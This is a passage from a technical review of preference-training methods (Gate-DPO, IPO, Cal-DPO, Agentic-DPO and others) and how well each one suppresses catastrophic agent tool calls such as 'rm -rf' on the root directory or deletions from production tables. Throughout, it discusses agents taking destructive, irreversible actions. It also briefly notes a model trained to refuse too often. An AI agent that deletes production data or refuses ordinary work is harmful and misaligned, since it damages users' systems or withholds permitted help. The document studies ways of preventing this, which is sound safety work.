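The statistic s summarizes how probable the response's tokens are. The gate g is half open when s equals the threshold τ, and k, set to 50, determines how sharply it opens. Training recomputes g at every step but treats it as a constant when taking the gradient.

They tried two versions of s. The sequence version is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.10. The token version is the probability below which a tenth of the tokens fall (the lowest decile), with τ = 0.005. Both produce a single gate for the whole response. Since s can't be negative, g can't fall below σ(−kτ), which is about 0.7% for the sequence version and 44% for the token version.

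To apply this to the two catastrophic calls, suppose each has 15 tokens. Two tokens in the near-miss call and three in the remote call are improbable, and they keep their earlier probabilities. Every other token has a probability close to 1.

| | Near-miss call | Remote call |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −9.9 | −23.0 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Sequence gate | 1.00 | 0.997 |
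| Second-lowest token probability | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Token gate | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Further fall before the sequence gate is half closed | 24.6 nats | 11.5 nats |

The table uses the second-lowest of the 15 probabilities as the lowest decile. Software that interpolates between neighbouring values would give a token gate of nearly 1 for the near-miss call and about 0.5 for the remote call.

The sequence gate is almost fully open for both calls, including the one with a probability of one in ten billion. Tool calls consist mostly of predictable formatting, so a dozen tokens with probabilities near 1 offset the few that are nearly impossible. The gate on the remote call is only half closed when the call has become about 100,000 times less likely. If the call's three improbable tokens contribute equally to that drop, the probability of `tmp/` after `rm -rf` has by then fallen from 0.20 to about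 0.05.

The token gate works better on the remote call, where it roughly halves the push from the start. It has little effect on the near-miss call, because a decile of 15 tokens skips the least likely one. A longer call would need a greater number of improbable tokens to close the gate, so extra arguments or a comment in the query could keep it open.

The gate also gives the chosen response more training, because the loss counts only g times the fall in the rejected call's log-probability and the pair therefore saturates later. After a fall of 50 nats, the coefficient is 1.3% of its starting value in plain DPO and 20% with g = 0.44.

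Because the loss saturates more slowly, it also keeps pushing the rejected call down for longer. With the gate at 44%, this push is weaker than plain DPO's until the call's log-probability has fallen by about 19 nats, and stronger after that. At 50 nats, it is more than six times as strong. The token gate therefore mainly slows the fall, and a long enough run could still make the log-probability very low.

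### Gate-DPO's results

Mouiche and Bahi compared the losses on Pythia-410M, using the same training data and probe texts as the plain DPO run described earlier. The numbers are average changes in log-probability, in nats.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
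| Gate-DPO, sequence version | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, token version | +1.3 | −7.6 | −3.9 |

DPO-Shift barely changed the outcome. The other methods all stopped the log-probability of the rejected responses from falling more than 7 to 9 nats, and this alone may explain much of their advantage. IPO's average margin was 8.5 nats even though its target at β = 0.1 is 5, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

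Cal-DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen responses nearly as much as Gate-DPO did, without a gate. The gap of 0.1 to 0.3 nats is small compared with the variation between runs. In the appendix where plain DPO lowered this log-probability by only 4.8 nats, the sequence gate raised it by 3.5. The evidence that limiting the rejected term helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the best methods.

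The gate made the chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two chat datasets. Its effect on the rejected responses of the two 7B models varied:

| Model | DPO | Sequence gate | Token gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | −10.45 | −1.58 | −0.77 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.88 | −0.41 | +0.08 |

Mouiche and Bahi describe the smaller falls in log-probability as less collapse, which is reasonable for chat answers that a rater liked slightly less. Smaller falls would be worse for a catastrophic call, because a fall of 10.45 nats prevents 99.997% of such calls, while a fall of 0.77 prevents about half. On LLaMA-7B, the token gate left the rejected responses slightly more likely than before training. When the gated run followed supervised training on both responses, the rejected responses gained 2.17 nats, which would make a catastrophic call almost nine times as likely.

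The cause is the dot product of the two gradients. With the gate, the rejected log-probability changes by about

```
s · ( g_c · g_r − g · |g_r|² )
```

where s is now the step size, g is the gate, and g_c and g_r are the gradients. The gate shrinks the downward push but leaves the upward carry-over from the chosen response at full strength. If the gate is nearly closed and the gradients point in similar directions, the rejected response gains probability. A near-miss call is more exposed to this than a remote call because it has more in common with the chosen one.

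The paper also compares the outputs of gated and ungated models. For each of 30 UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 picked the response closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated model won more than half the time in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. But 30 prompts is a small sample, and the comparisons reuse them, so the 32 results are far from independent. The paper says it ran each comparison twice, but 60 yes-or-no judgements can't produce a rate of 52.0% or 68.7%, so something in the described procedure or the reported rates must be wrong.

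One of the two training datasets, Anthropic's, includes dialogue about harmful requests, but Mouiche and Bahi didn't measure whether the models became safer. They leave the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to future work.

### Weakening the pairs meant to prevent disasters

A safety team might object that a gate weakens the pairs the team added to stop catastrophic acts. Suppose the gate worked as intended on tool calls, with s as the probability of the least likely token and k set to 1,000. The gate would start at 1.8% for the near-miss call and 0.7% for the remote one, so training would hardly push against either.

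Training against the remote call on an ordinary request seems to prevent almost nothing, because the agent already had only a one in ten billion chance of making it. The near-miss call, at one in 20,000, still matters, since an agent that handles a million such requests would empty the production table about 50 times. A loss that lowers the call's log-probability by 5 to 10 nats and then stops, as IPO or Cal-DPO is meant to, would prevent nearly all of those cases with much less squeezing than a 50-nat drop.

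The reply also holds only if the call's probability on the training prompt reflects the risk of the call on other prompts. In the rare, confusing situations described earlier, pairs built on ordinary requests help only if their effect generalizes, and a gate weakens that effect. IPO and Bounded-DPO have the same drawback, because they also stop lowering the call's probability once it has fallen somewhat on the training prompt.

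A more practical problem is that the gate measures the probability of the exact text, which can be low even when the agent is likely to take the action. Suppose an agent often deletes from production, and the rejected response is a deletion of this kind with a long preamble written by another model. If the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities is 0.05, the sequence gate is at 8%, so Gate-DPO would barely push against a mistake the agent makes regularly, only because the agent would have worded it differently. A trainer can avoid this by leaving the gate off for any action that appears in the agent's own samples.

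## Changes to the data

A trainer can also keep the DPO loss and change the pairs, most obviously the rejected responses. Some preference methods maximize the gap in quality between the two responses, while others minimize it. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the distribution that the rejected responses should come from.

### The ideal rejected distribution

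Let π* be the target policy, the one DPO should produce. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the ideal distribution for the rejected ones is

```
π_rejected(y)  ∝  π_ref(y) · [ π_ref(y) / π*(y) ]^β
```

Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's optimum gives the same result if we replace π_chosen with π_ref, set the optimum to π*, and solve for π_rejected.

The first factor is the reference model's own probability, so most rejected responses should be ones the model already produces. The factor in brackets favours responses that the target makes rarer, but a small β makes that preference slight. In this example, the target makes the staging deletion without a WHERE condition ten times rarer and both catastrophic calls 10,000 times rarer:

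| Response | Reference | Target | Ideal rejected share, β = 0.1 | Ideal rejected share, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging deletion with WHERE | 70% | 97% | 64% | 13% |
| Staging deletion without WHERE | 30% | 3% | 36% | 75% |
| Near-miss call | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 8,400 | 12% |
| Remote call | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 4 million |

At β = 0.1, a dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain the near-miss call as a rejected response about once and the remote call almost never. The correct call would be the most common rejected response. Training still works because DPO learns from how often each response wins. The correct call beats the deletion without WHERE in 25% of the pairs and loses to it in 19%, and this difference moves the policy to the target.

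We can also use the formula to find the target for which a given share is ideal. Suppose a safety team makes the remote call a tenth of all rejected responses. At β = 0.1, this share is ideal only for a target that makes the call more than 10⁹⁰ times rarer, a fall of over 200 nats in log-probability. The pair's coefficient reaches practically zero long before the call becomes that rare.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Every response must have a nonzero probability under all the policies, and the pairs must cover the whole space of responses. The chosen responses must come from the reference model, which is roughly true if the trainer first fine-tunes the model on them. One value of β must also fit every response. Won and colleagues support this last condition with a theorem about the two responses in a pair. However, almost any single pair has some β that fits it, while a dataset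 needs one β that fits all its pairs.

DPO recovered the target policy in tests of the theory on small softmax models with random logits. The logits came from a standard normal distribution, so hardly any response could be more than a few thousand times rarer than the most common one. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a call the model would make once in ten billion responses. A hand-written safety dataset also violates the theory's assumptions, since no team would label the correct call as rejected in 64% of its pairs. The formula is more useful as a warning that DPO's target policy becomes very extreme when a dataset is full of rejected calls the model would almost never make.

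### Supervised training on both responses

Ren and Sutherland propose ordinary supervised training on both the chosen and the rejected responses, followed by the usual DPO. The supervised training makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO begins, which should weaken squeezing.

The cut-off formula gives how likely the rejected response must be before the alternatives stop losing probability. In the earlier example, the agent has written `rm -rf`, and the probabilities of `build/`, `tmp/` and `cache/` are in the ratio 70 to 20 to 10. For a small step against `/`, `tmp/` stops losing probability once `/` has a probability of about 22%, and `cache/` stops at about 29%. Above 29%, all three directories gain probability, as intended.

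Ren and Sutherland trained one model on both responses and a baseline on the chosen ones alone, for two epochs each, and then ran identical DPO on both. ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared the answers. These are the win rates of the model trained on both responses:

| DPO epochs | ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The extra training made the model slightly worse before DPO, presumably because it had just learned to imitate the rejected answers. After DPO it was better, although the judges disagreed about how much. The greedy continuation also gained probability more slowly than in the baseline, as expected if the squeezing was weaker.

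Mouiche and Bahi repeated the procedure on Pythia-410M with less success. The chosen responses lost 12.2 nats with the extra stage and 11.9 without it. They conclude that a better starting point does not solve the problem. But unrelated text lost 20.3 nats instead of 27.6, so the extra stage did weaken the squeezing as intended. When they added the token version of their gate, the chosen responses gained 1.15 nats, but the gate achieved about the same without the extra stage.

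Applying this remedy to catastrophic tool calls would require first teaching the agent to wipe the machine. By the calculation above, the agent would have to aim `rm -rf` at the root directory more than a fifth of the time before the squeezing of `tmp/` stopped. Ren and Sutherland's premise is that making both responses more likely does little harm because both are often reasonably good, which is not true of a catastrophic call.

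DPO would then have to reverse the effect of supervised training. Suppose supervised training raises the probability of the rejected call from one in ten billion to one in ten. DPO measures its margin from this new starting point, so the call's log-probability has to fall by 20.7 nats just to return to its original value. At β = 0.1, that fall reduces the pair's coefficient by 78%. Supervised training may also have made other destructive commands more likely, and DPO would not necessarily lower all of them again. If the run were interrupted before DPO reversed these changes, the agent would still be prone to wiping disks.

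A safer variant, based on a suggestion by Ren and Sutherland, is to add further responses, such as rephrasings of the chosen one. For the staging request, the added responses could include the same query in another format or a check of the table before the deletion. The rejected call would stay improbable, but the distribution over good responses would become flatter, which also weakens squeezing. Ren and Sutherland did not test this variant, and a flatter distribution makes the agent less consistent, which is a drawback for tool calls.

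### Filtering by similarity

Razin and colleagues rank the preference pairs by length-normalized CHES score, a measure of how similar the two responses are, and train only on the least similar pairs. Computing the scores takes one forward pass over the dataset. In their refusal experiment, training on the least similar 5% of pairs raised refusal rates, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. When they kept more, refusal rates fell, as they had with the full dataset.

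These datasets are very small. The experiment had about 370 training prompts, so 5% is about 18 pairs and 15% is about 55. Training on fewer pairs could itself limit the damage, which might explain why refusals did not fall but hardly explains why they rose. The main comparison includes no random subset of the same size to test this effect.

The filter would probably keep the wrong catastrophic calls. A near-miss call has exactly the same hidden embeddings as the chosen call until the two diverge, and it keeps the same format afterwards, so it should score high. A remote call, or a destructive call paired with a written refusal, should score lower. If a dataset had equal numbers of near-miss and remote calls, a filter that keeps the lowest-scoring 15% of pairs might keep only remote ones, which target a one-in-ten-billion risk, and discard all the near-miss ones, which target a one-in-20,000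 risk.

Filtering by the score would also discard near-miss calls that help the chosen call, because the score doesn't measure whether a call helps or hurts.

A different filter would run both calls in a sandbox and discard the pair if both outcomes are acceptable or both are destructive. The refusal experiment suggests this filter because many of its high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers, so the responses were alike in outcome as well as in representation. A near-miss call resembles the chosen call only in representation, so the filter would keep it while removing the kind of pair that Razin and colleagues found harmful, though nobody seems to have tried this.

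### Rejected responses from the agent itself

Sampling rejected responses from the agent keeps them close to the policy, but it only yields calls the agent actually makes. If the trainer samples 50 responses to each of 10,000 staging requests, the near-miss call would appear about 25 times. The remote call would appear in roughly one of every 20,000 such datasets.

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, build this limit into their method. The chosen responses are the actions in expert runs, which are recordings of an agent doing a task correctly. At each step, the agent being trained proposes four actions. The method removes any that are equivalent to the expert's action or that the software can't parse, and uses the most probable of the rest as the rejected response. If none are left, it builds no pair for that step.

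If an agent omits WHERE 30% of the time, there is a 76% chance that at least one of four samples would contain that mistake. The agent would produce the near-miss call at only one step in 5,000. The method therefore trains mostly against ordinary mistakes and almost never against catastrophic ones.

The results show what a model can learn from likely mistakes. Chen and Yuille tested Qwen3.5 models on StableToolBench (tool use), τ-bench retail (customer service with a simulated user) and Mind2Web (tasks on websites). The table gives the results, in percent, for supervised training on the expert actions alone and for Agentic-DPO. Both varied the format of the calls in the same way.

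| Model | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 83.4 → 90.9 | 22.1 → 35.2 | 42.1 → 52.3 |
| 4B | 82.0 → 91.3 | 26.5 → 38.5 | 46.1 → 54.5 |
| 9B | 92.2 → 94.1 | 23.8 → 41.4 | 52.4 → 64.4 |

These gains are large, but the rejected actions may not account for all of them. Agentic-DPO keeps a supervised term with a weight of 0.5, while β is 0.008. Chen and Yuille prove that when the rejected actions come from the reference model, the first DPO step moves the logits in the same direction as supervised training. With these values, the DPO term would contribute less than 1% of that step. Later steps may differ more from supervised training, and the training code may scale the terms differently. But their experiment on the number of sampling rounds treats the supervised baseline as zero rounds of Agentic-DPO, so the full method may also have benefited from more supervised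 training.

Without the supervised term, the 2B model scored 72.5% on StableToolBench instead of 90.9%. All the benchmarks measure success at ordinary tasks, so the results are not evidence about safety. The preference pairs also cover only situations that appear in the expert runs, which may not include the confusing ones in which an agent deletes the wrong database.

Varying the format could still help with catastrophic pairs. This means rewriting both actions in the same new format or renaming the tools consistently in the prompt and the calls. An agent could then no longer satisfy the loss by learning to avoid the name `run_shell`, although it could still recognize a shell from the tool's description. When Chen and Yuille left out this variation, the 2B model's accuracy on altered versions of the tasks fell from 85.5% to 76.6%.

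*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* also samples from the policy, but focuses mainly on the chosen response. It argues that a stock refusal, such as a fixed apology, can also be a response the model would rarely produce, and that further training easily overwrites it. For DPO, its method samples 50 candidates per prompt and chooses one that is both safe and helpful. It normally rejects the most harmful candidate. If none is harmful, it rejects an unhelpful one, and if all are safe and helpful, it rejects the one with the weakest combination of safety and helpfulness.

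For an agent that never commits the catastrophic act, this fallback produces pairs of harmless responses. Training on them may make the agent more useful, but they contain no information about the act. They could also resemble the pairs of refusals that made Razin and colleagues' models less safe.

The study compared its pairs with the existing pairs of a safety dataset on three chat models. The table gives the share of harmful answers to AdvBench requests after DPO, and again after further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions:

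| Model | Existing pairs: after DPO | Then fine-tuned | Own samples: after DPO | Then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.06% | 75.4% | 0.19% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 86.8% | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 48.5% | 3.5% | 45.8% |

The model's own samples gave better results than the existing pairs in five of the six comparisons, but mostly by a few points. Closeness to the policy may not be the main reason. The existing pairs came from an Alpaca-7B model, so they should already have been close to Alpaca's policy, yet Alpaca's harmful rate after DPO improved by more percentage points than the other models' rates did. Picking the best and worst of 50 candidates could explain that improvement.

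Mistral's results also suggest that a very low probability may not protect an agent against later changes. Its rate of harmful answers on the test prompts was almost zero after DPO, but after later fine-tuning it was far higher than Vicuna's, which had started at 7.6%. However, the study measured harmful chat answers, and the log-probability of a specific tool call might behave differently.

The *Index SLM Technical Report*, on a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model, gives a similar reason for using the model's own refusals as chosen responses. Human-written refusals were improbable under the model, and training toward them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. The rejected response is the model's ordinary answer, so it is already on-policy. The report gives no figures comparing the two kinds of refusal, and its in-house test of DPO covers writing, knowledge and similar skills,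 but not safety.

A trainer could adapt this pipeline to get around the sampling limit. The pipeline used a system prompt to elicit the model's refusals. The trainer could use a different system prompt, in a sandbox, to make the agent write the destructive call, and then train on the pair without that prompt. The call would still be improbable, since nothing in the ordinary prompt leads to it. But any explanation around it would be in the agent's own words, so fewer of the improbable tokens would reflect only differences in style.

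The "tools" in *SaFeR-ToolKit* are written reasoning steps for judging a request with an image, and no software executes them. The rejected traces are damaged but mostly intact, and the policy has already learned the trace format from 6,000 supervised examples, so they are probably fairly close to what the policy would write. Because they are mostly intact, they probably also resemble the chosen traces closely enough for a CHES filter to remove many of them.

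On a 7-billion-parameter model, the safety score rose from 53.2 to 86.3 and the helpfulness score from 52.9 to 80.8, with no loss of general ability. These scores reflect supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning together, so they don't isolate the effect of the damaged traces. The approach would suit near-miss calls well. A trainer could change the database or remove the condition in the correct deletion, which would produce a dangerous call with no accidental differences in wording.

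### Training on the chosen response alone

For some pairs, the best change is to drop the rejected response and use ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen call. This still makes the agent's common mistakes rarer. If it raises the probability of WHERE from 0.70 to 0.99, the probability of ending the query at that point falls from 0.30 to at most 0.01. The updates shrink as the agent learns the call. Fine-tuning also skips the positions that occur only in the rejected call, where DPO causes the most squeezing.

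Dropping the rejected response is most justified when the request is ordinary and the agent would almost never make the rejected call. Training on such a pair prevents the least and can still disrupt legitimate work. Before dropping the response, the trainer should also sample the agent on awkward versions of the request, such as one involving a production database with "test" in its name. If the agent takes the rejected action under any wording of the request, that sample is a better rejected response than the hand-written call, and the pair should use the prompt that produced it. If the agent never takes the action and already makes the chosen call almost every time, the trainer can drop the whole prompt.

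It is harder to decide how to handle near-miss calls. A one-in-20,000 risk is large enough to matter but too small for a modest sample to reveal. A hand-written pair is reasonable here if its improbable tokens push the chosen call in the right direction and the loss stops after a few nats. A trainer who can't check either condition would do better to fine-tune on the correct call and have the software require confirmation before any deletion in production.

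The wording of the chosen response matters more when the trainer trains on that response alone. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* used supervised training on three base models to compare fixed refusals with explanations of why the particular request was harmful. The models gave harmful answers to 24–49% of the test requests after training on fixed refusals, and to 11–35% after training on explanations. After further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, these ranges rose to 75–87% and 59–70%, respectively. For an agent asked to wipe a disk, a sentence in its own words about what the command would destroy is therefore probably a better training response than a fixed refusal.
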